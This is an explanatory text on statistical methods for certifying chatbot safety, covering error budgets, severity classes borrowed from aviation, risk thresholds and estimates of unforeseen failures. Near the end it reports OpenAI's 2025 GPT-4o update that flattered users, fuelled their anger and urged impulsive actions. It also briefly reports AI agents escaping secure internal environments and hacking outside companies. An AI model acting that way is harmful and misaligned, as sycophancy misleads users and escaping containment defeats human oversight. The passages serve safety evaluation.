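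If the system meets its target everywhere, these bets do not make money on average, whichever groups the auditor picks, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. An auditor who suspects stories and sees two failures in the first 18 has a stake of about 22, and can stop and report that the system misses its target. The auditor does not need to fix the number of prompts or the list of groups in advance, and Zhou and colleagues sometimes reached conclusions with as few as 20 observations.

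Zhou and colleagues have a second test for concluding that a particular auditor will not find a weak group. Passing it certifies the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a weak group whenever one exists. A few experts following their intuitions can't guarantee this, so the researchers recommend combining expert knowledge with a systematic search.

### When the groups are very small

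Combining attributes soon leaves too little data for each group. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) count 2,592 groups for a European audit with three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. Spreading 12,000 prompts evenly over these groups would leave fewer than five per group. Even if a group had five prompts and no failures, the joint upper limit on its failure rate would be 89%.

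Kearns and colleagues allow for small groups by multiplying the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Only this product has to stay below a limit. They argue that some such allowance is unavoidable because nobody can accurately estimate the rate in a tiny group.

Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for the people an audit should protect. With a limit of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population has no protection, since even a difference of 100 percentage points would pass. The rule also rewards developers for having little data on a group. If a system's accuracy is 70 points lower for a group that makes up 1% of the data, the product is 0.007 and the system passes. If the developers collect more data on that group until it makes up 20%, the product rises to 0.14 and the same system fails.

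They would keep the same standard for every group and treat the shortage of data as uncertainty. Under their optimist's model, a system counts as fair until the data prove that it performs too badly for some group. Under their pessimist's model, it counts as fair only once the data prove that it performs well enough for every group. A safety certificate follows the pessimist's model. With 2,592 groups of five prompts and a tolerance of 1%, the two models lead to opposite conclusions about almost any system. Even a perfect result would not be enough under the pessimist's model, while under the optimist's model a system would count as fair until three of the five prompts in some group had failed.

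The debate has since moved to training. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes the point at which the uncertainty about a group exceeds the difference an auditor wants to measure. Beyond this point, developers who try to remove every observed difference make the system worse by correcting for noise. The paper proposes counting only the part of a difference that chance can't explain. If a group's failure rate is estimated at 12 points above everyone else's, with a confidence interval from 4 to 20, the score is 4. If the interval runs from −3 to 27, the score is zero.

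This is sensible for training, but a reader could easily mistake a zero for good news. A zero means only that the data have not established a difference, so a small group with a serious problem will often score zero, just as it would pass the optimist's test. In a certificate, the high limit shows this uncertainty, provided that the testers publish it instead of leaving the group out.

### Groups and harms that leave no trace in the data

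No method can guarantee a low failure rate for every group someone might define. As Kearns and colleagues note, a critic could define a group as the cases the system got wrong. That group's failure rate is 100% by construction. The purpose of fixing a collection of groups or a minimum group size is to exclude such definitions.

Groups missing from the pool of prompts are a more practical concern. If the suppliers wrote nothing in Welsh, the test doesn't cover Welsh requests, and splitting the data can't reveal a weakness there. The overall limit gives no protection either, because a group's limit is the overall limit divided by the group's share of the population the test covers, and that share is zero for Welsh.

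Regrouping can't recover a harm that the judge never recorded. Suppose the scoring rules cover dangerous instructions but not answers that encourage a lonely user to depend on the chatbot. Those answers count as safe however the testers redraw the categories. If the testers kept the full text of the answers, they can have a judge rescore it under a new rule. A rule written after reading some of the answers needs the same precautions as a category drawn after seeing the results, so the testers should apply it to answers that nobody has read.

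## Setting stricter limits for more severe harms

If every category has the same limit, a chatbot is allowed to give bomb-making instructions as often as careless tax advice. Testers can avoid this by setting a separate limit for each category. But lowering a limit tenfold takes about ten times as many test prompts, and someone has to decide which harms count as severe.

### A tolerance for each category

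Let τ_k (tau) be the tolerance for category k and δ_k the part of the error budget that goes to it. Testers fix both before the test, and the category passes if its upper limit is no higher than τ_k. With no failures the limit is about ln(1/δ_k)/n_k, so the smallest test that can pass has

n_k = ln(1/δ_k) / τ_k

prompts. If the δ_k add up to at most δ, the union bound ensures that every category that passes is within its tolerance, with joint confidence of at least 1 − δ.

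In the running example, a clean category's joint limit of 0.55% meets a tolerance of 1%, but testers could not meet a tolerance of 0.01% even if they used all 12,000 prompts on a single category.

The formula gives the number of prompts needed when there are no failures, so testers who expect a few failures need more. With δ_k = 2.5% and a tolerance of 1%, a category needs 369 prompts with no failures, or about 1,160 if it is to pass with as many as five. With a tolerance of 0.01%, it needs 36,900 prompts with no failures, or 55,700 to allow for one.

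### Dividing the permitted error

Suppose a certificate covers one severe category with a tolerance of 0.01% and one mild category with a tolerance of 1%, at 95% joint confidence. The testers can divide the 5% error budget between the two categories however they like, but how they divide it affects how large the test must be.

The cheapest division follows from a short calculation. Adding a small amount ε to δ_k saves about ε/(δ_k·τ_k) prompts, because the slope of ln(1/δ_k) is −1/δ_k. If this saving were larger in one category than in another, the testers could shrink the test by moving some of the budget to the category where it saves more. At the minimum, therefore, δ_k·τ_k is the same for every category, which makes δ_k proportional to 1/τ_k:

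δ_k = δ × (1/τ_k) / (1/τ_1 + … + 1/τ_K).

The category with the strictest tolerance gets the largest part of the permitted error. Here the ratio is 100 to 1.

| Division of the 5% | Error allowed, severe | Error allowed, mild | Prompts, severe | Prompts, mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 4.95% | 0.05% | 30,057 | 761 | 30,818 |
| Equal | 2.5% | 2.5% | 36,889 | 369 | 37,258 |
| Strict on the severe category | 0.1% | 4.9% | 69,078 | 302 | 69,380 |

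The severe category accounts for nearly all the prompts in every row, so it is also where extra error saves the most.

How the allowed error is divided matters more when there are more harm categories. With one severe category and eleven mild ones, an equal division allows the severe category only a 0.42% error, and the test needs about 60,800 prompts. The most efficient division needs 39,500. Giving half the allowed error to the severe category and dividing the rest equally among the other eleven requires 43,600, about a tenth more than the minimum.

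### Whether the cheapest division is defensible

The division of the 5% error allowance that requires the fewest tests seems backwards. A system that fails slightly more than 0.01% of the time in the severe category has nearly a 5% chance of passing there, compared with 0.05% for a system that slightly exceeds 1% in the mild category. Both certificates would state the same 95% confidence, so readers could not tell that almost all the doubt concerns the worst harm unless the testers published the division.

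One good reply is that the error mostly lets through systems that only slightly exceed the severe tolerance. With 30,057 prompts, a system at twice that tolerance passes about once in 400 tests, and a system at five times that tolerance passes less than once in three million.

The other is that the tolerances already reflect severity. Suppose a severe failure does 100 times as much harm as a mild one, and the tolerances are 0.01% for severe failures and 1% for mild ones. A system that fails at twice its tolerance produces 100 excess severe failures or 10,000 excess mild ones per million requests in that category, and the total harm is the same. A false limit is then equally harmful in either category, so there is no reason to guard against one more carefully than the other.

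This second reply assumes that harms add up in proportion. If a single failure could contribute to thousands of deaths, few people would equate it with any number of bad tax answers. The testers can account for this by weighting each false limit by the harm it would cause, C_k. If they minimise the number of prompts while holding the weighted sum of the δ_k fixed, δ_k becomes proportional to 1/(C_k·τ_k). The equal division is then right if a false limit in the severe category is 100 times as harmful as one in the mild category. The strict division in the table implies a ratio of about 4,900.

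Extra strictness also makes it harder for good systems to pass. A system with a severe failure rate of 0.001%, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 74% chance of a clean result under the division that requires the fewest tests, but only a 50% chance under the strict division.

The division of the budget that needs the fewest prompts is defensible if the tolerances were set to reflect the full severity of each harm and the certificate lists every δ_k. If the tolerances might not reflect full severity, giving the severe category half the budget is a precaution that adds few prompts. Testers who want more protection could lower that category's tolerance, which readers are more likely to notice than a smaller δ_k. The 69,078 clean prompts that support a limit of 0.01% with 99.9% confidence also support a limit of 0.0043% with 95% confidence.

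The zero-failure shortcut removes the need to divide the 5% among categories, because a perfect result on the whole test lets every category use all of it. The two categories would need 30,257 prompts in total, but one careless tax answer would block the certificate for weapons.

### How rare a failure a test can rule out

For the most severe harms, even a tolerance of 0.01% may be too high. Kaur calculates where clean tests stop being useful by comparing the hypothesis that a system fails at some rate p with the hypothesis that it fails at half that rate. A clean result favors the lower rate, under which it is more likely. With 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, however, a clean result is 77% as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so it is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

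If the odds must shift by at least a factor of two and testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, the boundary is a rate of about 0.0014%, below which no clean test they can run shifts the odds enough. The boundary depends on all of these settings, and requiring a factor of ten would raise it to 0.0046%. A clean test of 100,000 prompts still gives a valid upper limit of 0.003%, but it can't show that the true rate is 0.0005% rather than 0.001%.

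Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe system would pass, which the paper calls false certification:

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
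| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These are the chances that a system with the given failure rate would produce no failures, not the chances that a system that produced no failures is unsafe.

Kaur applied these standards to eight existing test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to keep false certification below 5% if the true failure rate is 1%, but none is large enough if the rate is 0.1%. Comparing two models is harder. If one model fails on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, the suites' chances of detecting the difference range from 15% to 59%, and an 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. The audit considers only the suites' size. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and some of the suites measure other things, such as how often a model refuses harmless requests.

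The amount of evidence required should depend on how bad a mistake would be, and Kaur gives a rule for this. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, a clean test has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts at a rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%. By this reasoning, a severe category needs both a lower tolerance and stronger evidence, which is a reason not to choose the division of the error budget that needs the fewest prompts.

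Below the boundary, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence instead of ever larger benchmarks. One possibility is a red-team campaign, in which experts adapt their attacks to the model's answers. Suppose, for illustration, that such a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then raises the odds that the model is acceptable by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at p = 0.1%. If the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, testers need a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a measurement. A campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts send.

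### Severity classes in civil aviation

Aircraft manufacturers have used a graded scale of this kind for decades. The current version is in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on safety rule 25.1309. In this guidance, a "failure condition" is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more faults or errors. Failure conditions with more severe effects must be less likely.

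| Class | Typical effects | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

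A fifth class, for conditions with no effect on safety, has no limit. The FAA says the terms are harmonised with the corresponding guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

The figure of one in a billion comes from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. Checking whether a whole aircraft met this limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit.

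The arithmetic is the same as for an equal split of the error budget, but the regulators divided the risk itself rather than the chance of a false statement about it. Their limit for each failure condition also depends on how many conditions are counted. If an aircraft had 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each could meet its limit while the total risk reached one in a million. The FAA has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, and it stresses that they are not targets for the accident rate.

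Nobody could verify a limit of one in a billion by testing the whole aircraft, since that would take about three billion flight hours without an occurrence. Manufacturers instead use failure rates for individual parts and work out which combinations would be catastrophic. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The FAA does not accept the calculation alone. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely, and that manufacturers look for common causes that could disable several parts together. For complex software, which may be impossible to test exhaustively, manufacturers must also follow a controlled development process that is more rigorous when the possible effects are more severe.

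AI developers can borrow the graded scale more easily than the method of proof. A chatbot might have a model that refuses dangerous requests and a filter that checks its answers. If each misses 1% of dangerous requests independently, 0.01% get past both. But if the same disguised requests get past both, the figure is 1%, and a developer who multiplied the two rates would underestimate the risk by a factor of 100.

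### From risk thresholds to tolerances

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose limits of this kind for the most advanced AI systems. A risk threshold is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. Besides aviation, they draw on the British nuclear industry, where the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require operators to keep reducing a risk between two such limits until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

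They take two main lessons from these industries. The first is that setting limits in the same unit, such as expected deaths, lets a company divide its safety budget consistently between preventing harm from cyberattacks and from biological weapons. The second is that fixing limits in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. But it also gives the company more reason to produce a low estimate.

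AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. At that level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards even for internal use. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds for decisions until risk estimates improve.

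Progress towards explicit risk limits has been slow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that capability thresholds still dominate, often with little attention to how likely harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored less than 25% for defining its risk tolerance, and many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover written commitments, so a company's actual practice could be better or worse.

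A tolerance in a safety certificate is not itself a risk threshold, because most unsafe answers do not lead to a disaster. To get from one to the other, a developer needs the number of relevant requests per year, N, and the probability q that an unsafe answer leads to the harm. If the accepted frequency of the harm is A per year, then

τ = A / (N·q).

Suppose users send 10,000 requests about dangerous weapons a year, one unsafe answer in 10,000 leads to an attack, and society accepts one such attack in 10,000 years. The tolerance, or highest acceptable rate of unsafe answers to these requests, is then 0.01%. If one unsafe answer in 1,000 leads to an attack, the tolerance falls to 0.001%, and the test needs ten times as many prompts.

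The number of requests can be measured, but q is usually little more than a guess. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes basing misuse thresholds on expected harm, using models of representative scenarios that separate the harm AI adds from the harm that would happen anyway. Such models make the assumptions behind q explicit, so others can dispute them. A certificate can then show only whether the system meets the resulting tolerance.

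### Mild and grave outcomes in one category

A tolerance for a category protects people from its worst outcomes only if the category does not contain much milder ones. The FAA's classes once had this problem. The "essential" class in its 1982 guidance covered both the "major" and the "hazardous" conditions of the British rules, although today's limits for the two differ by a factor of 100. The next version, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), required major conditions to be "improbable" and only implied a more serious grade among them. European regulators kept a separate hazardous class throughout, and the FAA added one in 2024.

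Suppose a chatbot is allowed a 1% failure rate in a category where 2% of requests could contribute to many deaths. Under the dilution bound, it could fail on half of those dangerous requests and still meet the limit. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 0.01% on them, testers could lower the category's overall limit to 0.0002%, which would require about 1.5 million test prompts with no failures. Testing the dangerous requests as a separate category would require about 30,000.

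Splitting the prompts does not help if the same prompt can lead to a mild or a severe failure. For example, a chatbot asked about a medicine might recommend a slightly high dose or a fatal one. In that case, testers can sort the failures by severity and set two limits for the same prompts, such as 1% for any unsafe answer and 0.01% for a potentially fatal one. The looser limit adds little testing, because the stricter one already requires about 30,000 prompts, which is far more than the looser one needs. As with categories, testers have to define in advance what counts as a potentially fatal answer.

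### Cases on the border between two classes

Even well-separated classes have a border, and a case that crosses it must meet a different limit. The FAA acknowledges that classifying failure conditions is "necessarily qualitative". A failure that kills two passengers is catastrophic because a note defines "multiple fatalities" as two or more, although it also seems to fit the FAA's description of a hazardous condition, which includes fatal injuries to a small number of people. One additional expected death can therefore lower the allowed probability by a factor of 100.

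The assumptions behind a classification matter as much as its wording. Manufacturers may take into account pilots' ability to notice and respond to a fault, which can move a condition into a milder class. The FAA wants evidence that pilots can do so in time, and it does not accept their response as a substitute for good design. An AI developer who rates a failure as mild because a human will review the output makes the same kind of assumption.

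There is no agreed threshold for severe AI harms. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, laws in California and New York define catastrophic risk by death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, raised the financial threshold for a severity level to $100 billion to better fit the experts' idea of a catastrophe. The change left a gap at $50 billion, which the researchers didn't fill with another level because that would have made the survey harder to answer. A $50 billion loss would be well above the legal threshold but below the survey's.

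A single borderline case can decide whether a category passes certification. Under the equal division in the table, the severe category has 36,889 prompts, all answered safely. Suppose the chatbot also gives one unsafe answer about converting a replica gun, and the testers file that prompt under a milder category that can pass despite several failures. If a reviewer moves the prompt to the severe category, the upper limit on that category's failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.015%, and it no longer passes. The milder category would hardly change.

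To keep the results from influencing how prompts are classified, testers can assign the classification to people who have not seen the answers, and can decide beforehand to put doubtful cases in the more severe class. That rule may enlarge the severe class and make the gravest cases a smaller share of it, so it works best when few cases are doubtful. If a dispute remains, testers can publish the limits under both classifications.

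### Stricter rules for users under 18

Severity also depends on who receives an answer. Koessler and colleagues mention that US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk limits for places with particularly vulnerable people, such as schools and hospitals. Similarly, according to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI's policies set stricter thresholds for users under 18 than for adults in areas including sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and access to age-restricted goods. For example, OpenAI trains the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with these users.

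These thresholds determine what the model may say, so in a certificate they belong to the scoring rule rather than the tolerated failure rate. Suppose a judge finds five unsafe answers among 1,000 under the adult rule and twelve among the same answers under the rule for teenagers. The observed failure rate rises from 0.5% to 1.2% although the model has not changed. Testers who want extra protection for teenagers can use the stricter rule, lower the tolerated failure rate, or do both, but they have to state which.

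The stricter rules apply to users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, so the protection depends on recognising them. If the system treats a tenth of teenagers' requests as coming from adults, a limit of 0.55% for recognised teenagers guarantees no better than about 10.5% for teenagers overall. OpenAI ran its six evaluations for this age group with the protections on, so the scores don't measure outcomes for teenagers mistaken for adults.

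OpenAI also warns in the card against reading these scores as failure rates in ordinary use, because it chose difficult conversations, many based on cases that earlier models had handled badly.

OpenAI says that scores from different cards are also not generally comparable, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time. If a developer promises a failure rate below 0.5% and later adopts a more lenient grader or easier prompts, the model could meet that tolerance without becoming safer. To compare two models against the same tolerance, testers have to run both on the same prompts and score them by the same rules.

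## Failures that no predefined category covers

A certificate for twelve harm categories covers only requests that belong to one of the twelve, and only harms that the judge's instructions describe. A chatbot can still fail on a request that fits none of the categories, or cause harm that the instructions omit. Testers can measure how many real requests their list leaves out, but running more prompts won't help them measure a harm that their judge never flags.

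### Requests that fit no category

A mislabeled request has a correct category somewhere on the list, but some requests have none. Let w_0 be the share of such requests in real use and p_0 the failure rate on them. The overall failure rate is then

w_0·p_0 + w_1·p_1 + … + w_K·p_K.

The certificate limits p_1 to p_K, but the test contained none of the leftover requests, so p_0 could be anything up to 1. The shares of the named categories add up to 1 − w_0. Hence

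overall failure rate ≤ w_0 + (1 − w_0) × the largest u_k.

If testing finds no failures in twelve categories, limiting each one's failure rate to 0.55%, and 3% of requests fall outside all twelve, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is 3.5%. Most of that limit comes from the requests outside the categories, which were never tested.

To estimate w_0, testers can draw 1,000 real requests at random and sort them into categories, without judging any answers. Suppose 20 fit no category. The 95% upper limit on w_0 is then 2.9%, and the overall limit is 3.4% with 90% joint confidence. Testing ten times as many prompts in every named category would lower the overall limit only to 2.9%. Running the chatbot on the 20 leftover requests can lower it much further. If the testers planned from the start to treat leftovers as a thirteenth category, and all 20 answers are safe, that category's limit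 is 24% and the overall limit falls to 1.2%.

A leftover category is awkward to maintain, though. Prompt writers have no description to work from, so testers have to collect cases from traffic, which a new product doesn't have yet. If leftovers make up 2% of requests, testers have to sort about 50,000 requests to find 1,000 leftovers. The mix of leftovers is also likely to change, because every new, unforeseen use of the chatbot ends up there, and the limit for the category holds only for the old mix.

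### Harms that the judge does not look for

Now suppose that every request fits a category, but some answers do a kind of harm that the scoring rules omit. The rate of harmful answers is

rate of answers with a listed harm + rate of answers with only an unlisted harm.

The test puts an upper bound only on the rate of listed harms. The judge marks every other answer as safe, so a chatbot that never commits a particular unlisted harm gets the same results as one that commits it in half its answers. If 12,000 prompts produce no listed harms, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of listed harms is 0.025%. With 12 million such prompts, the bound falls to 0.000025%, but the unlisted harm could still occur in nearly every answer.

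Testers can adjust a limit to account for a judge that misses a known fraction of unsafe answers, but no adjustment works for a harm that the judge never catches. Replacing written prompts with real traffic doesn't help if the same judge scores the answers.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of such a failure. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic than the last. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

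OpenAI had run its usual checks before the release. The automated tests, including those of the model's behavior, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, along with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests used for release decisions tracked sycophancy, although researchers at the company were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. Some experts who tried the model by hand reported that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

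More data of the same kind would not have helped. The trial already used real users' requests, but the company measured whether users liked the answers, and people often like being agreed with. OpenAI suspects that the sycophancy came partly from a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. A trial with a hundred times as many users would have measured their approval more precisely and could have made the update look like a safer choice.

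OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, so preventing this failure did not require discovering a new kind of harm. A simple comparison of the written rules with the list of release tests would have shown that no test covered sycophancy.

Such gaps seem to be common. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170, or 81%, test only for risks their designers defined beforehand. Another 33 search for new forms of familiar risks, for example by automatically varying attack prompts. Only five test for problems that researchers have documented elsewhere but seldom include in safety tests, as was roughly the case with sycophancy in April 2025. Two look for entirely unforeseen behavior, one by having language models write new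 tests and the other by letting several models interact. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with an explicit statement of what they leave out.

A few months later, OpenAI added two categories to its standard safety tests. One covers users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and the other covers unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on October 27, gives results for ChatGPT's default model as of October 3 and for the August 15 version, which OpenAI had released before these tests existed. Each score is the proportion of answers in which an automated grader found no violation of OpenAI's policies.

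| Category | August 15 model | October 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Threatening harassment (lowest of the eleven existing categories in August) | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Median of the eleven existing categories | 0.800 | 0.890 |
| Extremism (highest of the eleven existing categories in August) | 0.933 | 0.925 |

In August, the model did worse in both new categories than in any existing one. A certificate for the eleven existing categories could have been correct without revealing this.

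OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so low scores were partly inevitable, and the company warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The August model's low scores therefore don't mean that it failed three-quarters of distressed users. The existing tests are also deliberately hard, but developers had had more time to improve their models on them. The improvement by October looks smaller outside the tests. Failures in the tests fell by about 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance, while *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates reductions of 65% and about 80% in real traffic.

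The most prominent cases of 2026 are even further from anything on a list of harmful answers. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks report in *AISN #79* (2026) that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into outside companies. Testers who only score a chatbot's replies to users would not count such an attack under any category.

### Estimating what is still unseen

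Researchers who collect failures can estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of failures. The statistician I. J. Good published this method, now called the Good-Turing estimate, in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If 500 failures include 15 types that occurred only once, the estimate is 15/500, or 3%.

We can see why this works by removing each incident in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 499. It doesn't for 15 of the 500 incidents, which are the only ones of their type. So 3% of the incidents would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. On average, this method gives the right chance that the next incident will be of a new type after 499 incidents. The estimate is slightly too high after 500, because seeing another incident can only reduce that chance.

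*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore calls the estimate a conservative upper bound and proposes using it to decide when to release software. But the estimate is conservative only on average. In one of the paper's simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true figure averaged 27.7%. The estimate was at or above the true figure in only 53% of samples, so anyone who wants 95% confidence has to add a margin.

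The margin has to allow for two kinds of bad luck. The collection may have missed more than such collections usually do. According to a bound cited in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the chance that the unseen share exceeds its average by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n), however common or rare the types are. The collection may also contain unusually few types that occur once. Replacing one incident changes their number by at most two, and a standard result (McDiarmid's inequality) then limits the chance of an estimate ε or more below its average to e^(−ε²n/2). With s types seen once, and half of the error budget δ for each kind of bad luck,

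unseen share ≤ s/n + (1 + √2) × √(ln(2/δ)/n).

If 15 types of failure each occur exactly once in 500 incidents, the 95% upper limit is about 24%, which is 3% plus a margin of 20.7 percentage points. Reducing that margin to one percentage point would take about 215,000 incidents.

Splitting the collection can give a much lower limit. Suppose researchers list the types in a random half of the incidents and find that 10 of the other 250 fit none of them. Each of these 250 is an independent check of a fixed list, so the exact binomial bound limits the unseen share to 6.7%. Adding the newly found types to the list can only lower that share.

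A developer testing a system usually wants to check the limit repeatedly and stop once it is low enough, which would invalidate both calculations. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) solve this in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* with bets like those in the adaptive audit. For every possible value u of the remaining chance of a new type of failure, an imaginary gambler bets that the true chance is lower than u. The stake grows a little after each session without a new type and shrinks after a session with one. If the stake gets large enough, the developer can rule out u.

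New types of failure are common early in a test, and they would ruin a gambler who started betting at the beginning. The researchers therefore hold back part of the stake and start a new bet at every session. On SWE-Chat, a collection of real sessions with coding agents, their limit was lower than a Good-Turing limit corrected for repeated checks, and even lower than an uncorrected one, which is valid for only a single check.

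### What the estimate takes for granted

The calculation assumes that past incidents and the next one are independent draws from the same source. Reported AI incidents hardly meet this condition, since one scandal can prompt many similar reports, and new models and uses keep changing the source. The data must also record how often each type occurs. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas point out that a curated list with one entry per defect is therefore unsuitable. Every type on such a list occurs exactly once, so the estimate would be 100%.

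An incident can also involve several harms at once. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) extends the Good-Turing estimator to this case and gives a confidence interval that holds for any sample size. The extended version estimates the expected number of new harm types in the next incident, which is at least as large as the probability that the incident involves any new type.

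The estimate depends on how finely the researchers sort the incidents. If they put 500 incidents into 12 broad categories, each category will probably occur many times and the estimate will be zero. If they use 314 narrow types, the same incidents could easily include dozens of types that occur only once. The 3% in the example is the chance of a type that is new at the chosen level of detail.

More data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no single estimator of the unseen share has a relative error that approaches zero for every distribution of types as the sample grows. If a harm list leaves out many very rare types, the data may contain few examples of them.

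Above all, someone has to recognize each failure as a failure. Li, Hays and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new type of recognizable failure. They assume one function that detects failures and another that decides whether a failure is new. In one version, a cheap but imperfect judge, such as a language model, does part of the detecting, and people check enough of its verdicts to keep the limit valid. But the method can't reveal harms that the definition of failure leaves out. If the definition omits sycophancy, for example, a thousand sycophantic answers add nothing to the count of new types.

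### How often people choose "other"

Another way to check a list of harm categories is to add the option "other" and count how often it is used. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, did this with a browser extension that warns people about problems in their chatbot conversations. A separate language model reviews each exchange using 14 categories and "other". Three people applied the same options to 100 real chats and marked 111 issues, choosing "other" for four (3.6%). In a two-week study with 45 users, the model chose "other" for 1.4% of the issues it found.

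The researchers take this as a sign of broad coverage, but it is weak evidence of completeness, partly because the sample is small. Even if the 111 issues were independent, the 95% upper limit on how often "other" is used would be about 8%. The issues provide less information than that because all three people read the same chats.

A low figure for "other" can also mean that people force poorly fitting cases into existing categories. The model's instructions allow "other" only if there is a meaningful concern and none of the named categories fits cleanly. Whether a category fits is largely a matter of judgment. When a second person labeled 100 conversations that one of the researchers had already labeled, they chose exactly the same categories for only 45. If people often disagree about which category fits, there will be few cases that clearly don't fit any of them.

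People can mark a harm as "other" only if they notice it. The list deliberately excludes harms that can't be detected from a single conversation, such as job losses, so the count never includes them.

The same data suggest how much a shorter list can miss. About four-fifths of the category labels the model assigned were for possible hallucination, overconfidence, false claims about the chatbot's abilities, going beyond the request, flattery or human-like self-presentation. None of these has a direct counterpart among AILuminate's 12 hazards. Most of the flagged problems were minor, and the model's judgment is far from perfect, so this does not show that AILuminate omits four-fifths of serious harm. But two teams that define harm differently can each have a list that looks nearly complete.

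### Lists that keep growing

The MIT AI Risk Repository provides a rough check on how complete published lists are. Its first version contained 777 risks from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan, and the maintainers have expanded it three times since.

| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | 777 |
| December 2024 | 13 | 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | 600 |
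| December 2025 | 9 | 200 |

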